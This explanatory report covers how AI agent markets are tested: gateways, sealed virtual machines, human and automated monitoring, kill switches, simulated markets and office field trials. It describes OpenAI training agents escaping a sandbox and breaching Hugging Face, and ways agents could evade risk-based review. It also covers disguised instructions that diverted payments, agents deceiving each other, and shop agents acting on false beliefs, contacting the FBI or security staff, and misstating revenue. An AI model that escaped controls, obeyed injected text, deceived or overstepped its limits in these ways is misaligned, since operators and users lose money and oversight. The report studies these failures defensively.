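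The model also has to run inside the boundary. Developers offer many of the most capable models only through their own servers, so outside researchers who want a sealed market will usually have to choose a model that anyone can download. OpenAI can run its own models inside the boundary, but even its offline environment is not completely sealed. Although the agents have no permitted route to the internet, staff still need outside connections for some monitoring and testing, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

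### One purchase order through a gateway

Suppose a buying agent in the gated version of the office-supplies market tries to buy $180 worth of toner from one of the 20 approved suppliers. Its model produces a tool call that names the supplier, the product and the amount. The agent has no network connection of its own. In OpenShell, which *Airlock* builds on, a small program next to the agent intercepts each attempt to open a connection and forwards it to the supervisor, which acts as a gateway.

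The gateway must first identify the agent making each request, because limits and records apply to particular agents. It can't rely on a name in the message, since an agent can write any name. The operator can instead give each agent a separate connection to the gateway, or a secret token like those in the simulated company of *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*. Tokens work only as long as the agents cannot read one another's files.

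The gateway then refuses the request if the supplier isn't on the allowlist. OpenShell's supervisor checks the type of request as well as the address. An operator could use this to let an agent read a supplier's catalogue but not place an order.

An allowlist does not limit spending, and *Airlock* describes no spending limits, so the operator of a market needs another program that can interpret orders. For a $180 order, the program compares the amount with the $200 limit per order and with what is left for the whole population, and it should set the money aside in the same step. If $250 remains for the day and two agents each order $180 of toner at the same moment, a program that checks both orders before deducting either will approve $360.

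To place the order, the gateway needs a credential, such as the key to the buyer's account with the supplier. In *Airlock*, the agent holds only a fake key, which the supervisor replaces with the real one in requests to approved addresses. Anyone who tricks the agent into revealing its key gets nothing useful. The agent can still place foolish orders, because the gateway adds the real key to any order that passes the checks. A supplier's reply might also repeat the real key by accident, so *Airlock* recommends credentials that are of little use to someone who only has a copy.

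The gateway logs the agent, supplier, amount and decision before it opens the connection. If it logged them afterwards, a crash in between could leave a real order with no record.

The $180 order goes through without human approval, but a $900 order would need approval before the gateway added the key. The reviewer should see the order exactly as the gateway will send it, since the agent's own description might be wrong or misleading. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft faced this choice with an agent for its Azure cloud service. Human review would make the agent safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials would preserve its autonomy but increase the risk. Microsoft compromised by moving control from the model to the software around it.

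The supplier's confirmation also comes back through the gateway, and it may contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted text into the same prompt. The gateway can reduce this risk by passing on only the order number, the price and the delivery date. But the agent then misses anything else the supplier wrote, such as a note that a cheaper brand is in stock.

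### What an approved service can reach

A gateway controls a request only until it reaches an approved service. The service then acts with its own connections and authority, which the gateway can't monitor or limit. If one of the 20 suppliers is an online marketplace with 5,000 sellers, the allowlist still has 20 entries, but the agents can buy from 5,019 businesses. If another supplier automatically forwards orders to a factory, a burst of mistaken orders can change what the factory produces, even though no agent has contacted it. The sandbox therefore extends to whatever an approved service can reach on an agent's behalf.

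Services that only support the experiment can extend agents' reach in the same way. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. The agents that OpenAI set to attack its defences found flaws in almost every one of these services, and the flaws gave them limited forms of internet access. The marketplace in the example gives agents a wide reach even when it works as its owners intended, so an operator has to consider both normal use and flaws for every entry on the list.

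OpenAI has since patched software, tightened its network restrictions and informed the vendors. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it also said that the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The claim covers the monitors as well as the barriers, and it comes from OpenAI's test of its own system. The test was expensive. It used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, according to TechCentral.ie.

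Operators who cannot run such a test can still approve narrower access. A metrics service, for example, needs only numbers, so the gateway can block any text sent to it. The operator can also write a small program that only orders from three sellers in a marketplace, rather than approving the whole marketplace. Each restriction reduces what could go wrong at the outside service, but also reduces the number of counterparties that make the market realistic.

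### Airlock: protecting the supervisor from the agent

A supervisor gives little protection if the agent can take it over. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the software checked file access and processed incoming text at the same privilege level, so an attacker who gained control of the text processing could interfere with the access checks. Safety instructions in the prompt are weaker still, because text that arrives later can override them.

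*Airlock*, a design published by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft in November 2026, runs an agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines. The processor and its built-in software keep each machine's memory private, even from the host, the main software of the computer they run on. Ordinary virtual machines depend on the host to keep them apart. The agent's machine can send and receive data only through the supervisor's machine, which handles its network connections and files. An agent that gained complete control of its own machine would still have to go through the supervisor, whose rules it cannot change.

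The supervisor also sends its log entries to another computer, which stores them in a ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The supervisor waits for the ledger to confirm the entry before opening a new encrypted web connection. If somebody later takes over the supervisor, the earlier records survive, except perhaps for a few seconds of file access and other activity that does not wait for confirmation.

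These protections depend on the processor and its built-in software working as specified, the supervisor correctly handling hostile messages from the agent, and the user having chosen the right rules. The researchers assume that the agent is malicious and may be working with the host. Similarly, IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI now requires limits on access to hold even when an agent persistently tries to get around them.

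*Airlock* excludes physical attacks, attempts to halt the system, and errors in the agent's work from its scope. It reduces covert channels but does not eliminate them. It also excludes misuse of approved services, which is a large exclusion for a market. If the rules allow orders to a supplier, the design ensures that an order for 10,000 unwanted chairs goes through the supervisor and is logged, but does not stop it.

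The researchers measured the costs on a small development board, because no commercial processor with the necessary features was available.

| Operation | Result compared with the ordinary arrangement |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing files, except for forced writes | Up to 14% slower |
| Small writes, each forced onto the disk at once | 35% lower throughput; 2.5 times the delay |
| Exchanging very short messages (64 bytes) | 12% less delay |
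| Exchanging long messages (256 kilobytes) | More than twice the delay |
| Sending large amounts of data | 51–70% lower throughput |
| Complete agent tasks | 7% longer, or about 11% with the outside ledger |

The paper's summary reports losses of under 15% for file access and for the delay of short messages. This understates the loss for file access, because it leaves out forced writes, and overstates it for the shortest messages, which became faster. Forced writes matter to a market because a payment ledger should save each payment before confirming the trade.

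The figures for complete tasks are more useful for planning an experiment. The researchers ran 12 tasks six times in each arrangement, and the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The slowdown was modest because the agents spent more than 70% of the time waiting for the model. The ledger added about a quarter of a second to each new connection and brought the average to 95 seconds. These numbers are rough, since the agents took different numbers of steps from run to run and nobody checked whether their answers were correct. The board also had to imitate some of the missing hardware features in software, so the researchers expect lower overhead on the real hardware, which they haven't tested yet.

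They did not test a population either. If each of 1,000 agents had a supervisor as large as the one on the board, the supervisors alone would need 1,000 virtual processors and 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A trade between two agents would pass through two supervisors instead of one. To limit the population's total spending, the supervisors would also need to consult a shared service, which the operator would have to protect too.

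### How many people it takes to approve everything

Suppose that an operator wants a person to approve every outgoing action. If 1,000 agents each take 20 such actions an hour and each review takes two minutes, then

reviewers on duty = 1,000 × 20 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 667.

If the market runs day and night and reviewers work 40 hours a week, each reviewing position needs 4.2 people, so the operator has to employ about 2,800 reviewers. That is almost three for every agent, which defeats the purpose of automating the work.

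Reviewing a random 1% of the actions, or 200 of the 20,000 taken each hour, needs only about seven people on duty. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the agents take two harmful actions an hour, and the reviewers catch about one every 50 hours and miss the other 99.

Even this assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. At 30 reviews an hour, each reviewer would see a harmful action about once every 333 hours, or eight working weeks, and it would be hard to stay alert for that long. The gateway must also hold the selected actions until the reviewer decides, or the review will only reveal harm that has already happened.

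Random selection is useful for estimating how often agents take harmful actions, but it is a poor way to stop them. Suppose a program ranks all actions by risk and half of the harmful ones are in its top 1%. By checking that 1%, the same seven reviewers would catch one harmful action an hour, 50 times as many as with random selection. The catch rate would then depend on the ranking, and an agent that learned what makes an action look risky could evade review.

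Operators can also reduce the number of actions that a person has to review. If fixed rules on suppliers, amounts and products settle 95% of the cases, about 33 reviewers can check the rest. But the rules have to be narrow enough that the operator can accept anything they allow, and narrow rules exclude the unusual deals that an agent might be best at finding.

### Automated monitoring and its price

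Another AI system can examine far more activity than people can. The monitoring described in OpenAI's August post starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as its Sol model, during all training by trial and error and all tests that involve tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to any use of the model with tools.

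OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference is running a model to produce output), though it says the figure varies substantially between workloads. If cost is proportional to compute, monitoring a market whose agents cost $10,000 a day to run would add about $2,000 a day. Researchers who use a model on somebody else's servers usually can't reproduce the method because they don't have access to the model's internal activity.

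The monitors work faster than human reviewers but more slowly than a market. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. A population that takes 20,000 outgoing actions an hour could complete 10,000 before the alert and 10,000 more before the pause. A fixed spending limit at the gateway avoids this delay because it blocks any order over the limit before it goes through.

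To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the expanded system after the incident and knew what to look for. According to TechCentral.ie, the company also says that its monitors currently catch all attempts to get around its security, but it can know this only for attempts that it staged or later discovered.

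*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service for reliably stopping agents that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. The service gives each research job its own number. Whenever a job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. A monitoring system can cancel a job by its number, after which the model produces no more output for it. If Control Room fails, every request is refused, so the research stops instead of continuing unsupervised.

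Every job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that safety cases are not yet as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to act, because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking them each time. In the market of 1,000 agents, that is long enough for about 194 outgoing actions. Stopping the model does not recall an order that the gateway has already sent, or end a program that an agent has left running. The operator also needs to close the gateway and shut down the agents' machines, and then telephone the suppliers.

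## Simulations: agent markets in closed environments and the realism they lose

An operator who keeps agents away from real customers and money has to supply a market for them to trade in. Researchers were building such markets before language models could act as agents. In the AI Economist, which a team at Salesforce presented in 2020, simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while another program learned to set their taxes. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind described agents that learned by trial and error to barter apples for bananas, at rates that changed with the supply of each fruit. These results depend on worlds with few goods and a fixed set of moves. Unlike language-model agents, the agents in these worlds could not misdescribe their goods or misread a customer's request.

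The newer markets of language-model agents are closed in the economic sense, since no real goods or money change hands, but most are not strictly sealed because they depend on remotely hosted models.

### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which every customer and every business has its own agent. The customers' agents can search, ask questions and pay, and the businesses' agents can answer and propose orders. In one version the businesses sell Mexican food, and in another they are building contractors. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

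The researchers generated all the data. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent does not know at first which restaurants qualify or what they charge. The researchers score each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer wants, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12, and one who pays $10 at a restaurant without live music loses $10. Consumer welfare is the sum over all purchases. It leaves out the businesses' costs and profits, so it cannot show whether the market as a whole gained. The all-or-nothing rule also treats a near miss as the same loss as a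 meal the customer cannot eat.

When each customer's agent received the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. The agents did worse in a more realistic arrangement, where they had to write their own search queries and read through pages of ten results. Even then, every proprietary model did better than a shopper who picks at random among the restaurants with the right dishes, and better than one who picks the cheapest of those restaurants without checking the amenities.

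Agents made worse choices when they saw more search results. When the researchers raised the number of results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The size of this effect depends on how the researchers generated the restaurants. They designed a few, apparently three, around each customer's order, so at least 97 of the 100 results were designed for other customers. If most restaurants could serve most diners, a hasty choice would reduce welfare much less.

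The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which won between 60% and 100% of the time when three businesses competed. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although their results for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market (60% for the first proposal and 13.3% for the third) give a ratio of only 4.5. If real agents behaved this way, a restaurant might gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. But as Bansal and colleagues point out, neither the businesses nor the customers' agents could learn from experience. The experiment therefore shows that these models have the bias, but not whether sellers would learn to exploit it or buyers would learn to correct it.

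Some businesses lied in their descriptions by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or including text disguised as an instruction to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the disguised instructions often diverted all payments to the business that used them. The researchers wrote these lies in advance, so resisting them doesn't show that an agent could resist a seller who keeps trying new ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

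### Assistants of unequal ability

Some people will have better agents than others. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models negotiate in pairs, as buyer and seller, over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The researchers collected real retail prices for 100 products and used 50 of the products in the main tests. They asked GPT-4o to estimate wholesale costs because these are rarely public. Each pair had up to 30 rounds to agree on a price.

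The researchers used two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, as their baseline. Weaker models paid 1–2% more when they replaced the buyer and received 7–14% less when they replaced the seller. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the results mostly reflect property deals. These figures are sale prices, although Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' shortfall as lost profit. The percentage loss of profit would be much larger. If the seller's costs were 80% of the original price, a price 14% lower would cut the profit by 70%.

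Neither side could turn to anyone else. A buyer who can collect quotes from five competing sellers needs less negotiating skill than one who faces a single seller. Tomašev and colleagues cite this experiment when they warn that unequal assistants could widen economic inequality. The warning is plausible, but the experiment does not test it in a market with competition.

Some buying agents agreed to prices above the budget in their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B did so at a rate of 11.8% and GPT-3.5 at 6.3%, while the other seven models stayed below 5%. These averages depend on the budgets the researchers chose. Two of the five budget levels were at or below the seller's cost, which left no room for a profitable deal, and no model overspent when its budget matched or exceeded the retail price. With generous budgets, some agents made a different mistake by telling the seller how much they could spend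 and then paying more than the list price. The averages are weak evidence of how often ordinary shoppers would be overcharged, but they show that agents don't reliably stay within a budget written into their prompts.

Later work suggests that general ability is a poor guide to which agent will win. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 supply-contract negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which only the buyer knew the demand for the product. Swapping which company's model acted as the seller shifted the division of the gains by 7–18 percentage points, and swapping a stronger and a weaker model from the same company shifted it by roughly 17. Alibaba's most capable model was the weakest seller against models from other companies. The instruction in the prompt about how patient to be had the biggest influence on the split, and an agent's owner can change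 it for free. A market test with one company's model and one set of prompts may therefore reveal little about a population of agents with many owners.

### Price wars and false identities

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates two ways a market can fail. In the first, five firms, normally all running on the same model, sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit plus $2 a day in overheads. About 30 scripted customers arrive each day, look at a few firms and buy from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market for good.

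When each customer could see three firms, the results varied greatly by model. Over three runs, 13 of the 15 firms running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 10 of the 15 on GPT-5.4 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three runs is a small sample, but the rules were the same for every model, so the difference is probably real.

The bankruptcy rates depend on the rules. If the firms share 30 sales a day equally, each sells six units and has overheads of 33 cents a unit, so it loses money at any price below $1.33, even if it never sells below unit cost. The profit formula also deducts 5% of a firm's cash every day, which alone would shrink $500 to about $107 in a month. Without this deduction, firms would survive longer price wars.

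When customers could see all five firms, at least 65% of the firms failed, even when every firm had instructions to keep its price above cost. Karten and colleagues attribute this to fiercer undercutting. The market's design is another cause, because the products are identical and a firm that charges one cent more than its rivals sells nothing that day. Real shops keep some customers through location, habit or faster delivery. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they left out differences between products, and they think real complexity would probably make the failures worse, but adding product differences seems more likely to reduce them.

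In the Gemini markets, prices ended at 3.4 times cost once most firms had failed. A lone survivor with 30 sales a day would make about $70 a day before the deduction from its cash. In most real markets, a profit like that would attract a new competitor, but the simulation doesn't allow new firms to enter.

Their second market has 12 buyers and 12 sellers of used cars. One dishonest seller controls three, six or nine of the 12 seller identities and advertises poor cars as good ones. When an identity's reputation falls below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the seller replaces it with a new one that starts at 0.8. With nine false identities, the dishonest seller took 10–17% of the revenue, depending on the buyers' model. Buyers protected themselves mainly by buying less, and bids fell from about ten per round with three false identities to six with nine. A platform that checked identity documents,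 or gave newcomers a lower starting score, would make this fraud more expensive. Karten and colleagues instructed the seller to deceive, but *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that agents running simulated vending businesses misled one another in emails without such instructions.

### Sellers who change their prices

Having restaurants that never adjust to their customers is a serious limitation. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) measured how much difference such adjustment can make. It simulated a car-rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by language models that anyone can download. The sellers charge about $70 a day for a car that costs them $80, and they make up the difference with two fees in the small print. One is a refuelling charge of up to $15, which only the renter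 can avoid, by filling the tank. The other is an optional extra of up to $12, which the seller adds by default and an assistant can cancel online.

Huang and Xiao let each market run without assistants for eight periods and then copied it. In some copies, half the renters received an assistant, and in others nobody did. They also froze the sellers' terms in some copies and let the sellers change them in others. With frozen terms, assistants that could cancel the extra saved their users $13.70 per rental day. When the sellers could respond, they cut their fees and raised their daily rates, and the saving fell to $8.70. Looking only at the frozen markets would have overstated the lasting benefit by more than half.

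The rest of the result depends heavily on the simulated people. Unassisted renters opened the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas field tracking cited by Huang and Xiao found that 0.1–1% of shoppers open a licence agreement. The simulated renters also often failed to finish booking, and about one in seven unassisted rental days ended without a car, which cost the renter $120 in taxis. Over two-fifths of the $8.70 came from assistants completing the booking. The researchers say real people may not need this help as much.

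The choice of model for the sellers mattered just as much. When Huang and Xiao replaced only that model with one from another family, the share of cases in which a seller charged no fees in a period rose from 19% to 87%. A policy-maker using the simulation to find out whether assistants would get rid of hidden fees could therefore get either answer, depending on which model played the sellers.

### What a closed market leaves out

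A closed market can have thousands of realistic products and still lack the people and pressures that set their prices. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) models a district of Pokhara, Nepal, with real building outlines, 735 businesses with price lists and 3,981 items for sale, but all 100 residents are language models. Economic realism has at least seven components that a more detailed map would not supply.

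| Component | Usual substitute | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Demand that responds | Recorded prices and sales, or a formula | Recorded prices ignore the agents' trades; a formula responds only as its author expected |
| People who adapt or cheat | Model-played customers and scripted fraudsters | The models behave differently from people, and scripts contain only known tricks |
| Real losses and liability | Play money, scores, or paid participants | Nobody stands to lose their own savings or face a lawsuit |
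| Free entry | A fixed list of firms | No newcomer undercuts high prices or replaces a bankrupt firm |
| Agents from different developers | A few public models with similar prompts | Private tools, instructions and training are missing |
| Rare events | Recorded crises and invented shocks | The agents meet only events that have happened before or that a researcher imagined |
| Institutions | Rules in the software, such as reputation scores | Enforcement is instant, free and certain |

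*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares customers played by a language model with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the first part of a conversation and asked it to write the customer's next message. A second model then classified both the real and the simulated message.

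The simulated customers closely matched real customers who went on to buy, but were much less like those who did not. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages and seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9%. For simulated non-buyers, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient made the simulated buyers too reluctant and left most of the contrast in place. If the office-supplies market used customers like these, a pushy sales agent would look more successful than it is. However, the evidence comes from one unusual service, where customers may hesitate for reasons that do not apply to office supplies.

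Using paid human participants only partly solves the problem. As Chen points out, a participant told to book a flight has been given the wish to fly and cannot show how a customer loses interest. Researchers could let participants keep any money they do not spend, which would give them a reason to refuse a bad deal, but the amounts would usually be too small to reproduce the behaviour of a firm close to bankruptcy.

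Economists often expect competing traders to settle near the price at which supply equals demand, but Huang and Xiao cite *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) as evidence that language models do not always do so. High prices in a simulated market may therefore result from its rules, from collusion, or from poor trading by the models that play firms.

Institutions are easy to code into a simulation but hard to make realistic. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates experts, such as car mechanics, who can cheat customers because they know better what the customers need. A liability rule was enough to solve this problem in one-off deals. In repeated deals without the rule, experts became more honest when customers could recognise them, although much dishonesty remained. A simulation can apply a liability rule to every deal automatically. In a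 real economy, a cheated customer has to find the seller, prove the loss and collect the money, and a seller that is only a named account may have disappeared by then.

Rare events are even less likely to appear in short runs. *Market-Bench* (2026) has 20 agents and eight types of goods but lasts only six time steps. If a supplier fails once in 1,000 steps on average, a six-step run has about a 0.6% chance of including a failure. Researchers can cause one deliberately, but that tests the agents on a failure the researchers already know how to describe.

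### Why recorded prices mislead more as the population grows

Suppose 1,000 buying agents each order ten boxes of paper in a simulation that uses a recorded price of $10. The simulation records a total cost of $100,000 for the 10,000 boxes. In a real market, that much buying would use up the cheapest stock and raise the price. If, for illustration, each box bought raised the price of the next by $0.002, the last box would cost about $30 and the average box about $20, for a total of about $200,000.

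If N is the number of boxes, p the starting price and k the rise in price per box, then

real bill ≈ pN + kN²/2.

The simulation counts only the first part, pN. The omitted second part is the error, and it grows with the square of the number of boxes because each purchase raises the price for every later buyer.

| Agents | Amount booked | Approximate real bill | Error as a share of the amount booked |
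|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100.10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | $10,000 | $11,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | 100% |

With ten times as many agents, the error is 100 times as large in dollars and ten times as large as a percentage. A researcher testing a single agent could reasonably ignore it, but the same price data become badly misleading with 1,000 such agents.

The agents would also behave differently if they saw the price rise. If none of them would pay more than $15, they would stop after buying about 2,500 boxes for roughly $31,250. The simulation would still record all 10,000 boxes as bought, so any conclusion about whether the firms had enough paper would be wrong too.

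The sum assumes that everyone is buying. If half of the agents sold paper while the other half bought it, their effects on the price would largely cancel. So the error is greatest when many agents act alike, which is more likely if they run on the same model and read the same news. The constant rise of $0.002 is also a simplification, and it suits a sudden rush better than a month of ordinary trade, in which suppliers restock and prices fall again.

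Live data do not solve the problem, because the real market does not react to the simulated trades of DeepFund's agents, even though they see today's prices. Researchers who simulate the reaction have to choose a value for k, but they can repeat the experiment with several values. A finding that holds with k at both $0.0005 and $0.005 deserves more trust than one that appears only when trades do not move prices.

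### What researchers gain from repeating a market

Researchers can rerun a closed market with the same buyers and change only one thing, which they cannot do with real customers. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, used such reruns to find a mistake in their own work. They had simulated a hotel-booking platform where two protective rules stopped sellers from asking about a buyer's budget and from making optional extras compulsory. In the first version, the rules appeared to increase welfare by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units with three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

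However, the agents under the rules had also used a different order form, which let buyers decline individual extras. Once all agents used the same form, the three differences became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8. The researchers then took the four cases with the largest gains for the biggest model and ran each three more times. The average gain fell from 229 units to 37.6, with a margin of error that included zero. Zhu and Chang conclude only that their simulation cannot show whether the rules work. The models were small and already old in 2026, so the numbers matter less than the method. A company testing the two versions on real guests would have had different guests each time and might never have noticed the form's effect.

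Repetition also changed one of Huang and Xiao's results. They tested whether assistants raise car rental prices for people without one. In the first ten markets, these people paid $1.71 more per rental day (±$1.61), which suggested a small burden. In 20 further markets, they paid $0.28 less (±$1.14). Across all 30, they paid $0.38 more, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The paper describes the 20 later markets as complete in one place and still running in another, so the combined figure is provisional.

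A crash in a closed market also leaves no unpaid suppliers or unemployed staff, so researchers can repeat it with and without a remedy, which no regulator could do with a real industry. Karten and colleagues added firms instructed to keep their prices above cost. When each customer saw only one firm, three such firms out of five were enough to cut bankruptcies to 20% or less with all three models. They also trained a small model to keep prices steady. Before the training, none of the ordinary firms that competed with it survived, and afterwards 68% did.

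Failures in a closed market are easier to interpret than successes. If an agent exceeds a budget clearly stated in its instructions, even though nobody tried hard to trick it, its owner has good reason to enforce the budget by some means other than instructions, whatever the exact failure rate. If the agent stays within its budget, it has done so only against the sellers the researchers gave it, and it may still overspend with others.

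## Field trials: agents trading with real people and real money

A few developers have let agents run small shops or sell people's belongings, with little money at stake, to see how they deal with real customers. The closest comparison between simulated and real trading comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models. It had agents run much the same vending business in a simulation and then in an office.

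### The simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each model a simulated vending machine, $500 and a bill of $2 a day. The agent could search the web, email wholesalers and keep notes. If it emailed a real wholesaler, GPT-4o wrote the reply, using real information about the company. A second AI agent, standing in for a human helper, filled the machine and collected the cash. The environment was not sealed, because the web searches went to a live search engine, but no real goods or money changed hands.

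A formula simulated the customers. For each product, GPT-4o estimated a normal price, the sales at that price and how much sales would change if the price changed. The program then adjusted sales for the day, the season, the weather and the variety on offer. These simulated customers respond to prices, but they cannot haggle, complain or ask for something that isn't in the machine.

Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. The other seven models averaged between $274 and $594. Results varied widely between runs of the same model. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476. Net worth includes both cash and unsold stock at its wholesale price, and only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash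 than it began with.

Most failures started with a small mistake about a delivery. The agent assumed its goods had arrived on the morning of the expected date, tried to restock too early and got an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action over products that had already arrived.

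### The same business in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also secretly played the wholesaler, because the agent's email tool could not send real emails. The customers and their payments were real, but the supply side was partly simulated.

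The shop lost money. In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the companies used newer models and better tools and opened more machines.

| | *Vending-Bench* | *Project Vend*, first phase | *Project Vend*, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Length | Up to 2,000 messages a run | About a month | Several months |
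| Customers | A formula | Anthropic staff | Anthropic staff in three cities |
| Supply | Replies written by GPT-4o | Andon Labs, in secret | Online research, with a human check before purchases |
| Physical work | A second AI agent | Andon Labs staff | Andon Labs and Anthropic staff |
| Result | Best average $2,218, from $500 | A loss | Few loss-making weeks by the end |

### Which failures needed real customers

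The simulation had shown that an agent can lose track of reality over a long run, and the same happened in the office. On 31 March 2025, the office agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. By the next morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, and when employees objected it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. As in the FBI episode, the agent acted on a false belief and then appealed to an authority. The office agent returned to normal within about a day, whereas the simulated agents rarely recovered. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how it ended, but notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since the agent's instructions described email when it was using Slack. Disguising a closed channel as an open one may therefore make such episodes more likely, though one episode is not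 enough to establish this.

Customers in *Vending-Bench* could not bargain, but Anthropic employees talked the real shop's agent into many discount codes and some free products, including a tungsten cube. The agent offered Anthropic staff 25% off, although they were almost all of its customers. It announced an end to discounts but was offering them again within days. It also sold metal cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero that employees could get free from the fridge next to it. The simulation's sales formula covers only the products in the machine, so free drinks nearby could not have affected sales there.

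Customers in the second phase tried stranger things. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shop's agent and its AI manager were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded the agent, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the manager, and the agent ended up announcing that a human employee had become chief executive. A designer who thought to put an onion contract into a simulation would already have known to guard against it.

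These customers were not typical, since many were deliberately trying to make the agent misbehave. People in an ordinary office might play fewer pranks, while a shop open to the whole internet might attract fraudsters with more to gain than these customers had. The trial is therefore good evidence about the kinds of failure to expect, but not about how often they would happen.

### Which improvements came from models and tools

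Comparing the two phases cannot isolate the effect of a better model, because Anthropic and Andon Labs also changed the agent's setup between phases. They gave it a customer database, a web browser and a display of each product's cost. They required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and they added two more agents, one to design merchandise and one to act as manager. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most useful changes. It also notes that customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have improved the results even without the other changes.

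After the AI manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. In one message, it reported quarterly revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the shortfall by $63.55. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the manager, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues had warned that layers of protection add little if they fail together, and here the manager and the shopkeeper it was checking were both easy to persuade.

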